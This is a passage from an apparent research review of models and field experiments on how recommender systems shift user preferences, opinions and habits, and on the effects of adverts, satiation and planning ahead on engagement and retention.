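The drift to extremes depends partly on the assumed click rule. Someone at 0.3 clicks on a fully favourable article 65% of the time, and the model has no moderate articles that might suit her better. Under this rule, the recommender can always get more clicks from a more extreme reader. If people instead prefer articles close to their own position, it can get just as many from a moderate reader.

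### Preferences that turn towards what the user likes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe tastes that have many features at once, such as the genres and themes of films. The user's preferences are an arrow p of length 1, and each film is another such arrow, q. Her rating of a film is p·q, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for the opposite of her taste. After she watches q, her preferences become

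p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η measures how impressionable she is. A film she likes turns her arrow towards it, and a film she dislikes turns her arrow away.

If the app shows the same film repeatedly, each viewing divides the tangent of the angle between the user's preferences and the film by 1 + η. (The published formula understates this rate, but its proof has the correct one.) With η = 0.1, a film that starts at 80° from her preferences gets a rating of 0.17. After 20 viewings the angle is 40° and she rates the film at 0.76. After 40 viewings the angle is 7° and her rating is 0.99. If she starts out disliking the film, her preferences approach its exact opposite instead. Both the film's arrow and its opposite are fixed points.

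An app therefore needs very little information about her to get high ratings. Any film at less than a right angle to her preferences will do, because she will come to love it. If the film starts at 60° to her preferences, the app loses only about 4.5 rating points in total compared with a perfect match at every visit, however long it runs. If there is no information about which side she is on, the app can show one film for a while and switch to one on the other side if her reactions are mostly negative. Its expected loss then grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits.

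In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a good rating is worth the same for every film. If the app earned more from some films than from others, and gave enough weight to future earnings, it would choose the most lucrative film among those the user already leans towards and keep recommending it until her taste shifted to match. The model leaves out the boredom that could stop this, which is a large omission when the same film is shown repeatedly. The next section covers satiation.

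If the app gives each user the film that suits her best, users whose tastes start out near the same film all converge on it, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. The population need not split into two camps, but with a small catalogue and many users, tastes become less varied than they were at the start.

### A policy that leaves preferences alone

Dean and Morgenstern then give the app a different goal, which is to keep the user's preferences close to where they began. Always showing her the best match does not achieve this, because unless some film matches her preferences exactly, even the nearest one shifts them towards itself.

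Their solution is to pick films at random, in proportions that make the pulls cancel. If two films lie 30° to either side of her preferences, the app shows each one half the time. If they lie 20° to one side and 40° to the other, it shows the nearer one about 60% of the time.

Cancelling the pulls is not always enough to keep her preferences in place. If two equally likely films lie on either side of her preferences, each 60° away, their pulls cancel at first. But a chance move towards one film makes her like it more and the other less, so the next viewings tend to increase the imbalance. This mix keeps her preferences in place only if each film is within 45° of them. In general, the app has to choose probabilities αᵢ for the films qᵢ so that her original preferences are the dominant eigenvector of the matrix Σ αᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ, the direction that this matrix stretches most. Dean and Morgenstern show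 how to check whether a catalogue allows this by using convex optimisation, a standard and fast method.

The guarantee also requires the user to become less impressionable over time, with η shrinking in proportion to 1/t. If η stays constant, her preferences keep fluctuating. The app also needs her original preferences as an input, but each film it shows her to estimate them changes her current preferences slightly. Dean and Morgenstern prove that her ratings contain enough information to distinguish her original preferences from nearby ones, provided the films cover all the features, but they leave a working estimation method to future research.

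Leaving preferences alone also has a drawback, because the app gets lower ratings. With films at 30° on either side, she rates each one at about 0.87, whereas her rating of a single repeated film would approach 1, so the app's ratings are about 13% lower than they could eventually be. A later section covers a less strict approach, which allows preferences to shift but penalises the shift.

### Rewarding engagement too much

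Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study an app that does plan ahead, for a network of users who influence one another. On a single topic, the opinion of user i changes at the speed

ẋᵢ = a(x₀ᵢ − xᵢ) + (uᵢ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ).

The first term pulls her towards her inner belief x₀ᵢ, the second towards the position uᵢ that the app recommends to her, and the third towards her neighbours' opinions. In the full model, her opinions on different topics also affect each other. Opinions and recommendations can be any positive or negative number.

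The app minimises a running cost, added up over an infinite future without discounting. It counts engagement as a benefit equal to w·x·u, the product of opinion and recommendation times a weight w. Against this it sets penalties for

- polarisation, x², with weight P;
- drift from the opinion the user would hold without recommendations, with weight D;
- exposure to strong recommendations, u², with weight X; and
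- mismatch between recommendation and opinion, (u − x)², with weight M.

A fifth penalty discourages the app from giving neighbours very different recommendations.

Measuring engagement by a product rewards extremity as well as agreement. A user at 2 who gets a recommendation of 2 brings four times as much engagement as a user at 1 who gets a recommendation of 1, although both match perfectly. The penalties have to outweigh this reward. Mariano and Frasca prove that they do so in every direction if

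P + D + M > (w + 2M)² / (4(X + M)).

When weights differ between users or topics, the condition uses the least favourable value of each weight. The condition guarantees that the quadratic part of the cost is positive however extreme the opinions and recommendations become.

The simplest case has one user, one topic and a neutral inner belief, with the other four weights at 1. The running cost is then 3x² − (w + 2)xu + 2u². For a given opinion x, the recommendation u = (w + 2)x/4 minimises this cost, and the minimum is (3 − (w + 2)²/8)x². This is positive only when w is below √24 − 2, or about 2.9. At that limit, the minimising recommendation is 1.22 times as extreme as the user's opinion.

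Raising P from 1 to 4 raises the limit on the engagement weight w from 2.9 to 4.9. Raising M never raises the limit above 3, however large M becomes, because the app can avoid the mismatch penalty by matching an extreme opinion with an extreme recommendation. An earlier version of the model, in Mariano and Frasca's *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), has no mismatch penalty, and the same calculation gives a limit of 2.83.

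### What happens past the limit

The outcome depends on how strongly the user's inner belief pulls her opinion back. Suppose the pull is weak, with a = 0.1. When w is exactly at the limit, recommending 1.22 times her current opinion has zero cost, and any other recommendation has a positive cost. The zero-cost policy is therefore optimal, and under it her opinion grows forever at about 12% per unit of time. Mariano and Frasca construct a similar case with two topics, in which the optimal policy does nothing to stop the growth because the growth doesn't affect the cost. If w is slightly above the limit, the app can use the growth to reduce its total cost without bound.

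Now suppose the pull is strong, with a = 1. To hold her at x, the app has to recommend 2x, which produces a loss of (7 − 2w)x² per unit of time. For w between 2.9 and 3.5, holding her at an extreme opinion still produces a net loss, so the best policy lets her return to neutral. Meeting the condition therefore guarantees stability, but some users stay stable even when it is broken.

At w = 3.5, no policy is optimal. If the app lets an initial opinion x₁ fade at a rate r, its total net benefit is (1.25 − r)x₁², so slower fading is always better. The benefit is 1.15x₁² at a rate of 0.1 and 1.24x₁² at 0.01. But holding the opinion in place has no net benefit, so the app can get as close as it likes to 1.25x₁² but never reach it. Mariano and Frasca give an example of this with two topics. When w is above 3.5, the app gains from holding the user at an extreme opinion, and it gains more if the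 opinion is more extreme.

Opinions can grow without limit in the model only because its recommendations are unbounded, which Mariano and Frasca list as a limitation. A real app can't show anything more extreme than the most extreme item in its catalogue. With that bound, the unstable policies would presumably make users' opinions as extreme as the catalogue allows and keep them there, much as one-sided news does in the model of Rossi and colleagues.

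### Who sets the fixed point

When the condition holds, the app's problem has a well-behaved solution. In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca show that the weights then determine a single best resting point for the whole network, and that the optimal policy steers opinions to it from any start. For one user with an inner belief of 1, a = 1 and the other four weights at 1, the resting point is (8 − w) / (14 − 4w):

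| Engagement weight, w | Long-run recommendation | Long-run opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.38 |
| 2.8 | 2.71 | 1.86 |

If the app puts no weight on engagement, it moderates her opinion. At an engagement weight of w = 2, it leaves her opinion where it would have been without the app. At w = 2.8, it holds her opinion at almost twice the strength of her inner belief, even though the cost function penalises polarisation and drift and satisfies the positivity condition. Stability alone therefore doesn't protect users from large shifts.

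The planner chooses this fixed point, as in the satisfaction model of Calvano and colleagues. With different weights, the same user would settle elsewhere. In the news model of Rossi and colleagues, nobody chooses the outcome. The reader's two possible long-run opinions depend on how she weighs news against her original view and on the recommender's randomness, and her early clicks determine which one she reaches. Dean and Morgenstern's model combines the two, because the app picks which film to repeat and the user's own dynamics carry her towards it.

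The models also differ in what happens when the app stops steering. A reader at 0.6 in the news example who starts to get balanced news moves back towards 0.15, and after ten articles only about 3% of the gap remains on average. Mariano and Frasca's users likewise return to the opinions they would hold without recommendations. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, nothing pulls preferences back, so a user keeps her new taste until other content changes it. How long a recommender's effects last therefore depends on how strongly people are attached to their original views, which these models assume rather than measure.

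### Individuals who move inside a population that does not

*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) applies the update rule of Rossi and colleagues to a large population, but lets content take any position on a line and has users respond best to whatever is closest to their own opinion. Extreme users are then no more valuable than moderate ones, and opinions don't automatically drift outwards. In one simulation, opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 2 while the content clusters around 0, and most opinions move towards 0.

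The app tries a random item at fixed intervals and otherwise repeats the item that has got the best response so far. As a user's opinion approaches the current item, a random item becomes less likely to match it better. If the trial items are evenly spread between −1 and 1, the chance of a better match equals the distance between her opinion and the current item, as long as her opinion isn't too near the ends of the range. At a distance of 0.05, each trial has a one in twenty chance of success. A user can therefore become stuck with an item the app first showed her at random.

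In the limiting case, the app makes only one random trial and repeats that item, at position u₀, for ever. A user who began at x₀ ends up at

k·x₀ + (1 − k)·u₀, where k = a / (1 − b).

Here k measures her attachment to her original opinion. Suppose that opinions and content both follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. After the app has influenced users, their opinions follow a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of σ√(k² + (1 − k)²), but the typical user has moved by √2·(1 − k)σ (a root-mean-square average). With k = 0.1, the spread of opinions shrinks by only 9%, while the typical user moves by 1.27 standard deviations. Her new opinion is almost unrelated to her old one, with a correlation of just 0.11. As k approaches zero, users in effect swap places, so the distribution returns to its original shape.

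Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated apps that try a new item every 1 to 21 steps. When users had little attachment to their original opinions, the settings that shifted individuals most tended to change the population's distribution least, and vice versa. This pattern faded as attachment increased. It also depends on what content is available. In the bell-curve example, the distribution doesn't change because the content has the same spread as the opinions. If the content clusters elsewhere, weakly attached users follow it and the whole distribution moves.

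Personalised news can also split readers' opinions without changing the average. If a population of neutral readers all followed the model of Rossi and colleagues, with the figures in the table on randomness, about half would end up at 0.45 and half at −0.45, so the average would stay at zero. A poll that reported the full distribution of answers would reveal this split, but it would miss the swapping of places in the bell-curve example. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after to detect that.

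## Satiation, habit and users who push back

Calvano and colleagues can prove that the optimal path moves the user's state in only one direction because their model of the user is simple. Her state is a single number that changes only when the app shows her something, the app can trade it for revenue at a fixed rate, and she never thinks ahead. Other models drop one or more of these assumptions, and the result then holds in some cases but not in others.

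### Content that tires and recovers

In the satisfaction model, a song pleases the user as much on the hundredth play in a row as on the first. Bandit models of satiation instead let an item's payoff depend on how recently the app showed it. In the recharging bandits of Immorlica and Kleinberg, which *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023) extends, the payoff grows with the time since the last showing, but at a decreasing rate. In blocking bandits, an item is unavailable for a fixed number of rounds after each use. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) tracks a satiation level that rises with repeated showings and falls when the item isn't shown.

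In this invented example, an app has a comedy series and a news clip. The comedy earns 4 cents if the user also saw it at her last visit, 7 after one visit without it, 9 after two and 10 after three or more. The news always earns 5 cents, and the user always comes back.

| Repeating schedule | Earnings per round (cents) | Average per visit (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy only | 4 | 4.00 |
| News only | 5 | 5.00 |
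| Comedy, news | 7 + 5 | 6.00 |
| Comedy, news, news | 9 + 5 + 5 | 6.33 |
| Comedy, news, news, news | 10 + 5 + 5 + 5 | 6.25 |

A greedy app brings the comedy back after one visit, as soon as it earns more than the news, and averages 6 cents. A planner waits one visit longer. The planner's schedule is also the best one if the app discounts future earnings by a factor of 0.9 per visit.

A greedy policy loses little here because the comedy recovers quickly at first and then more slowly. With this kind of recovery, a greedy policy always earns at least half of the maximum, a result that *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) credits to Kleinberg and Immorlica. The paper also shows that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly when recovery is abrupt. For example, one item might earn 1 cent if the user didn't see it on the previous visit and 0.01 cents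 if she did, while the only other item earns nothing. A greedy app shows the first item on every visit and earns 1.99 cents over 100 visits, while an app that alternates between the two items earns 50 cents.

The best policy is still stationary if the state is the number of visits since the user last saw each item. But the policy is not monotone, and the state does not settle at a fixed point. In the comedy example, the state cycles through 1, 2, 3. The no-crossing argument fails because the app gains most by showing an item to the user who has gone longest without it, so a user at 3 drops to 1 while a user at 1 rises to 2.

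The earlier app stopped alternating between a gift and a long advert once it had a good item in between. That remedy doesn't work here, where alternating is best for any news clip that earns between 1 and 10 cents, because it is worth resting a favourite when the user has tired of it and bringing it back after the break.

### Breaks that raise the number of visits

A user can also tire of the whole app. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, borrow the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. The predator is the user's rate of visits v, and the prey is her interest z, which lies between 0 and 1. At a share p of visits, the app suggests a break instead of showing an item. The two quantities change at the speeds

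v̇ = v[ b(1 − p)z − a ] and ż = z[ g(1 − z) − d(1 − p)v ].

Good content strengthens the user's habit of visiting at rate b, and the habit decays at rate a. Her interest recovers at rate g, and each item she consumes depletes it at rate d.

When interest is high, visits increase until they have used it up. They then fall, interest recovers and the cycle starts again. The swings shrink over time. Setting both speeds to zero gives the resting point:

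z = a / (b(1 − p)) and v = (bg/ad) · z(1 − z).

Visits are therefore proportional to z(1 − z), which is largest when interest is at one half. To keep interest there, the app suggests a break on a fraction p = 1 − 2a/b of visits. If b is less than 2a, interest is already above one half, so breaks only reduce visits.

For example, with b = 4a, interest settles at a quarter without breaks. Suggesting a break at every second visit raises it to a half and increases visits by a third. But the user now sees an item at only half of her visits, so the number of items she sees falls by a third. In this model, breaks always reduce the number of items seen, which equals (g/d)(1 − z) per unit of time. Breaks therefore help an app whose goal is more visits, but not one that earns a fixed amount per item or advert.

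Saig and Rosenfeld tested a method for learning each user's best break rate on simulated users built from a million real film ratings. The method raised visits by 5.98% over a policy without breaks. A simpler rule, which suggests a break whenever use passes a threshold, raised them by 5.74% with the best threshold but did harm with a slightly lower one. The simulated users followed a step-by-step version of the same equations, so the test shows that the method can find good break rates if people behave as the model assumes, but it is not evidence that they do.

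The user settles at a fixed point, but her path to it is not monotone. Visits keep rising for a while after interest has begun to fall, which a single state variable could not capture. The policy is trivially stationary because the chance of a break is constant, regardless of her current state. Saig and Rosenfeld search only among policies of this kind, so one that gave breaks only when her interest was low might do better.

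### Adverts in AI answers

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, apply the trade-off to AI systems that answer questions directly, such as ChatGPT. Each time a user without a subscription asks a question, the company decides whether to put an advert in the answer. One counter goes up whenever she uses an answer without an advert, and a higher count makes her more likely to stay. A second counter goes up whenever she uses an answer with an advert, and a higher count makes her more likely to leave permanently. Once the first counter reaches a threshold, she subscribes and sees no more adverts.

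The best policy is a cutoff rule, under which the company shows an advert only if it earns more than it costs in later revenue. Suppose that a user stays with probability 0.95 after an ad-free answer and 0.90 after one with an advert, that she is worth 100 cents to the company if she stays, and that the discount factor is 0.95. The advert lowers her chance of staying by 0.05, so it has to earn at least 0.95 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.75 cents. The cutoff is higher for users who dislike adverts more and for questions where an ad-free answer impresses them more. It also rises as a user gets close to subscribing, because one more ad-free answer may be enough to persuade her.

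In simulations with 500 users and 20 periods, showing adverts in every answer brought in money early but drove users away, while never showing them gained the most subscribers but had the largest initial cost. The best policy was between these two. Switching late to answers without adverts did not make up for the earlier adverts.

This policy is stationary once the state includes both counters and the current question. The content can still switch back and forth, since a question about insurance may justify an advert and the next one, about a poem, may not. The process has no fixed point at which the company keeps making the same choice, and it ends when the user subscribes or leaves. Each counter is monotone only because Zhang and colleagues gave it no way to go down, so an advert from two years ago counts as much as one from today. If annoyance faded, the company would have a reason to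 space its adverts out, as the app in the comedy example rests its favourite.

### Habit

A habit can make a user want an app more while she enjoys it less. The standard economic account is Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction (1988), in which past use builds up a stock that fades slowly. A larger stock makes further use more attractive (reinforcement) but lowers wellbeing at any given level of use (tolerance).

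As an illustration with invented figures, let h be a user's habit and m her minutes on the app today. Her enjoyment is m(10 + 0.1h) − m²/2 − 2.4h, and tomorrow's habit is 0.7h + m. If she considers only today, she chooses m = 10 + 0.1h. On the first day she has no habit, spends 10 minutes and gets 50 units of enjoyment. Her habit then rises steadily to 50, and by then she spends 15 minutes a day and gets −7.5. She doesn't stop, because a day without the app would at that point give her −120. If she had kept to 6 minutes a day from the start, her daily enjoyment would have settled at +6.

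Becker and Murphy's user foresees all this and chooses her use accordingly. Her habit still moves in only one direction over time, because it is a single number and the problem is the same every day. If reinforcement is strong, habit can have a critical level, like the Skiba states described earlier, below which use dwindles and above which it grows to a high level. To explain binges, in which use repeatedly rises and falls, Becker and Murphy had to add a second stock.

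In Ichihashi and Kim's model, the platforms do the planning instead of the user, and they plan only once. According to Culverhouse College of Business' *How Does Competition Interact with Addictive Social Media Platforms and Their Users?*, platforms set their addictiveness before a consumer decides which of them to join and how to divide her attention. The model compresses reinforcement and tolerance into that one decision. It has no state that changes over time, so it cannot show whether the best path is monotone. In the model, limits on use may lead platforms to become less addictive and leave consumers better off, and letting platforms charge can also reduce addictiveness.

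If an app instead adjusted its content daily, with habit as the only state, the one-way result would still hold whenever the trade-off between revenue and habit had increasing differences. Under that condition, the result can fail only if a second quantity, such as boredom, changes at its own pace.

### Keeping the user waiting for an answer

Some users come to an app to find something out and leave once they know enough, so the app gains by withholding information. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) work out how it should do so when the user is fully rational, knows what the app is doing and can leave at any time.

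In their main example, she has to choose between two options that she initially thinks are equally likely to be right. She gains 1 for the right choice, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 2 per unit of time. She can absorb information only at a limited rate, reducing entropy, a measure of her uncertainty, by at most 1 per unit of time. Entropy here is 0.69 at even odds and 0 at certainty.

If she controlled the flow of information, she would stop once she was 73% sure. That would take 0.11 units of time on average and leave her with a net gain of 0.24. An app that earns from her time keeps her until her expected gain from choosing well only just covers the cost of waiting. If she ends up sure to degree q, this happens when

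2q − 1 = 2(0.69 − H(q)),

where H(q) is the remaining entropy. The solution is a q of about 92%. She stays almost four times as long, 0.42 units on average, and the whole gain of 0.85 goes on waiting. She ends up better informed but no better off than if the app had not existed.

The app can't achieve this by informing her gradually, because she would leave on reaching 73%. Instead it shows her nothing useful until a single decisive signal arrives at a random moment. While she waits, the chance that the signal will arrive in the next minute stays the same. Her expected remaining wait therefore stays the same too, so if staying was worthwhile at the start, it remains worthwhile until the signal arrives.

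This also makes the policy credible without any promise from the app. If the user became surer before the signal came, she would leave. If she became less sure, more information would be worth more to her, and the app would gain by making her wait longer for it. Hébert and Zhong show that a credible policy must keep her as uncertain as she was at the start until the signal comes. If she starts out 30% sure of one option, her belief may jump to 70% and back, since both beliefs are equally uncertain, but it can't move gradually between them.

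What the app shows the user depends on how it makes money. If it earns from all her attention, it tells her only about the question she cares about, but in more depth than she would choose. If it earns only from attention to irrelevant material, such as clicks on adverts, it gives her exactly the information she would have chosen and adds enough of that material to cancel out her gain from the information.

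With even initial odds, the policy is stationary and the user's belief stays constant until it jumps, which could be in either direction. The app cannot plan to move her belief in one direction, because a rational user who could predict where her belief was heading would already hold that belief.

A stationary policy is not always optimal in a related model from *Getting the Agent to Wait* (Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh, 2024), where both sides discount the future instead of paying a fixed cost of time. Suppose a user gains 1 for a right choice and nothing for a wrong one, has even odds without help and discounts at 10% a day. She will wait 6.9 days for a certain answer, or keep waiting as long as the answer has a 10% chance of arriving each day. If the app discounts at 20%, it gets 3.75 discounted days of her time from the fixed delay and 3.33 from the random one. If it discounts at 5%, it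 gets 5.86 from the fixed delay and 6.67 from the random one.

With a fixed delay, the user's belief is the same on the sixth day as on the first, but the app has to treat her differently because it has promised her an answer. The state must therefore include the time left on the promise as well as her belief. The app also needs a way to commit to the deadline, since on the sixth day it would benefit from restarting the wait. When a patient app and its user begin with sufficiently different beliefs, however, the familiar pattern partly returns, and without news their beliefs move towards a resting point and stay there until the answer arrives.

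### Users who train the algorithm

People who know that an app learns from their behaviour can change how they behave to influence it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* studies a user who benefits most from one kind of content but spends longer on another, more tempting kind. She controls whether she starts but not when she stops. An app that maximises time therefore does better by showing her the tempting kind, and she has to turn that content down to change what the app shows her.

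Let the tempting content be worth 9 to her and the better content 10. In the hardest case, most other users are happy with the tempting content, so the app always begins with it. If she accepts, she gets 9 at every step. If she refuses once, she gets nothing at that step, but the app learns what type of user she is and shows her the better content from then on. With a discount factor γ, refusing pays if

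γ · 10 / (1 − γ) > 9 / (1 − γ),

which means γ > 0.9. The paper expresses foresight as a horizon of 1 / (1 − γ) steps, so she has to look more than 10 steps ahead. In general, the critical horizon is the value of the better content divided by the difference between the two. Users whose options are nearly equal need the most foresight, although they also have the least to gain.

A button that signals disinterest makes this easier if pressing it only slightly reduces her utility. Suppose that pressing it reduces her utility by 0.5 and that she spends twice as long on the tempting content as on the better kind. She can now press the button and still accept the tempting content almost half the time, which shortens the critical horizon from 10 steps to 6. A smaller loss shortens it further, to 5.5 steps as the loss approaches zero. Even then, the app can infer something about her type when she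 presses the button, because users who prefer the tempting content have no reason to ask for less of it.

The app's best policy depends only on its current beliefs about the user's type. It takes a weighted sum of the probabilities of the types and shows the tempting content if the sum is zero or more. In the hardest case, one refusal makes the app certain of her type, and its belief and choice then stay fixed at the point she wanted. If she sometimes accepts the tempting content, the app's belief can move back and forth before it settles.

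All of this assumes the app knows how each type of user behaves and that it responds perfectly. A real user can't be sure that skipping a video will have any effect, so she has less reason to do it.

### Users who click less when their views drift

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, study a simpler defence, in which the user clicks less once she notices that her opinion has moved too far from where it started. The opinion model resembles that of Rossi and colleagues, except that content influences her only if she clicks on it. When she doesn't click, her opinion moves towards her original view and the views of the people around her.

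Suppose an app always recommends content at position 1 to a user who has no social contacts and whose original opinion is 0. When she clicks, her new opinion is half the content's position plus a tenth of her current opinion, so every click takes her to 0.5 or beyond. When she doesn't click, her opinion shrinks to a fifth of its current value. If she tolerates a drift of up to 0.35, and her chance of clicking falls by a factor of 1.2 each time she exceeds it, ten clicks reduce that chance from 90% to about 15%. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that her chance of clicking goes to zero whenever constant clicking would take her past her limit. Her opinion then returns to 0. If she has social contacts who keep clicking, the content still reaches her through them, and her opinion returns only part of the way.

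The user is better off if she cares enough about keeping her views, but she gives up whatever she enjoyed about the content. Her chance of clicking also never rises again, even after her opinion has recovered, so the defence is harsher than necessary. As a next step, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh suggest letting it rise.

Her opinion moves away and then comes back, so it converges to a fixed point but not monotonically. The app in the proof never changes its recommendation, so the result doesn't tell us what the app's best policy would be. An app that planned ahead would have to track both her opinion and her willingness to click, and with these figures it could do much better. If it showed her content at position 0.6, her opinion would rise only to 0.33, and she would keep clicking 90% of the time. The risk of losing clicks would then limit the drift without her having to click less, but the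 app would still hold her just inside the limit of what she tolerates.

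## What experiments and running systems show

In all of these models, what an app shows today changes how its users behave later. Companies have measured this effect for adverts across tens of millions of people. There is less evidence on whether apps benefit from planning ahead or whether feeds change beliefs, and the least on whether an app that plans ahead keeps its users at a threshold.

### Adverts now and use later

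Companies usually test a change on a random group of users for a few days or weeks. Pandora, a music-streaming service, tested different numbers of adverts for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for almost 35 million listeners. Nine groups, each of about 1.8 million people, heard averages ranging from 2.7 to 5.0 adverts an hour, and a control group of 18 million heard the usual 3.6.

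By the final month, each additional advert per hour reduced listening time by 2.08%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, at about three times its size in the first month or two. Most of the drop came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether, and only about 18% came from shorter listening on active days. This pattern resembles the model of Calvano and colleagues, in which satisfaction determines whether the user visits.

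The slow growth suggests that bad experiences accumulate, and the levelling off fits the variant of the model in which satisfaction fades. If a user carries 90% of her satisfaction over from one visit to the next and the extra adverts lower it by one unit per visit, her total loss approaches a limit of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 units. In the basic version, every extra advert lowers satisfaction permanently, so the groups should keep drifting apart for as long as lower satisfaction means fewer visits. The gap may also have levelled off because the listeners who disliked adverts most had all left by then.

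Google found similar curves for another user state, the willingness to click on search adverts (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). The company showed two groups different adverts for months, then showed both groups the same ones, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from the earlier exposure. The researchers also followed the change as it happened by comparing long-exposed users each day with users who had only just received the new version. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts, average willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Google then cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

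Pandora's listeners reacted too weakly to adverts for the same argument to apply there. The group with the most adverts heard 38% more adverts per hour than the control group and listened 2.9% less, so it still heard about a third more in total. This comparison ignores the price of adverts, which may fall when there are more of them, and the listeners who switched to a paid subscription. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. Listening again took over a year to settle, but subscriptions settled in less than six months. The paper estimates that tailoring the number of adverts to each user could raise subscription profits by 7% without reducing advertising profits, while lowering consumer welfare by 2% on average.

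On Facebook, the effect of adverts seems to appear quickly and then stay about the same. Since 2013, the company has kept a random group of users, 0.5% of the total in 2022, almost free of adverts. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries and found that those with adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those in this group. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,810 American users a browser extension, which hid 82% of adverts for some of them. This raised their time on the site by 6% over six weeks, and a broader index of their engagement stayed about as high over 19 weeks. Weeks with few adverts had nearly as large an effect as years with few adverts, although the two samples are too different for a close comparison.

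The choice of adverts mattered more than their number. For another group, the extension replaced each user's adverts with ones that Facebook had chosen for other people, and time on the site fell by 13% in the long run. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a search engine experiment in which people who saw more adverts were more satisfied than those who saw fewer. In the satisfaction model, an advert that pleases the user would have a positive effect E as well as positive revenue, so the app would face no trade-off.

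### When a short test gives the wrong answer

Planning ahead is only useful if the content that does best now sometimes does worse later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that a change which helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Two months is short, however, compared with the year or more Pandora's listeners took to adjust. A short test can also get the direction of an effect right but its size badly wrong, as a one-month test at Pandora would have.

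The known reversals mostly involve the quality of content, which is where the models expect a conflict. Sigerson and colleagues list several:

- Facebook stopped sending people its less relevant notifications. Time on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.
- Facebook removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group, including a penalty for clickbait. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.
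- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks and up after three months.
- Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately gave some people worse results. They searched more to complete the same task, but gradually came back less often.

In all four cases, a company that judged by the first few weeks of activity would have picked the version that did worse later. The experts thought published work exaggerates how common such reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

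### What planning ahead gains

Rafieian (2022), in *Optimizing User Engagement through Adaptive Ad Sequencing*, calculates the value of planning ahead when choosing adverts, using data from a large network in Asia that places them inside mobile apps. The network shows a new advert every minute and chooses partly at random, so its records contain many different sequences. Rafieian used these records to estimate how each advert affects the chance of a click, the chance that the user leaves and the response to later adverts, then used dynamic programming to find the policy with the most expected clicks per session.

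Rafieian tested this policy on held-out records, using separately trained models to predict the clicks, and did not run it on live users. It got 5.76% more clicks than a greedy policy, the usual practice in the industry. Sessions were only 0.2% longer, so almost all the gain came from a better response to each advert. The policy shows a greater variety of adverts and, towards the end of a session, repeats them less often and at longer intervals. This is closer to the comedy series in the satiation example, which does better after a rest, than to an app that invests in satisfaction to keep its users.

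Live tests have mostly produced small gains in how often people return. Of the four tests in the table, three are of systems described earlier, which value later behaviour as well as the immediate response. The fourth, from *ConAlign* (2026), is of a Kuaishou recommender designed to recover interests that biased training data had hidden.

| System | Size and length of test | Effect on return or retention |
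|---|---|---|
| Pinterest home feed, with rewards for deeper sessions (Wang and colleagues) | 1.5% of traffic, 3–4 weeks | Weekly users +0.1% |
| Pinterest related items, with rewards for returning to saved items (*Save, Revisit, Retain*) | About 12 million users per group, two months | Clicks on saved items at later visits +0.95% to +1.42% |
| Kuaishou short videos, with reinforcement learning (Li and colleagues) | 20% of users, November–December 2024 | Weekly retention +0.021% |
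| Kuaishou short videos, with correction for biased data (*ConAlign*) | 10% of traffic | Daily users +0.069% |

The last system does not plan ahead, yet its gain is of the same order as those of the systems that do. A small rise in retention is therefore weak evidence that planning caused it, since better matching can have the same effect. Companies still value such gains because they have so many users. Even a 0.02% increase on a base of a billion people would add 200,000 active users, though this is fewer than the millions that Li and colleagues claim.

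One of Pinterest's tests also shows how an average can mislead. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for items that users open and close within a second. Overall results for the home feed improved, but a longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less often. The team then lowered the limit to half a second for these users. In a month-long test of the new version, the trend in return visits was positive for both groups.

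*Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a much larger gain from a live test of a system that recommends shows. For recently released shows, each recommendation led to over 50% more use in the following 60 days than under the control. Both systems aimed at long-term use, but the control learned only from full 60-day outcomes, while the new system also learned from early signs. The test therefore measures the benefit of learning sooner about new shows, not the benefit of optimising for long-term use.

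### Use that people would rather avoid

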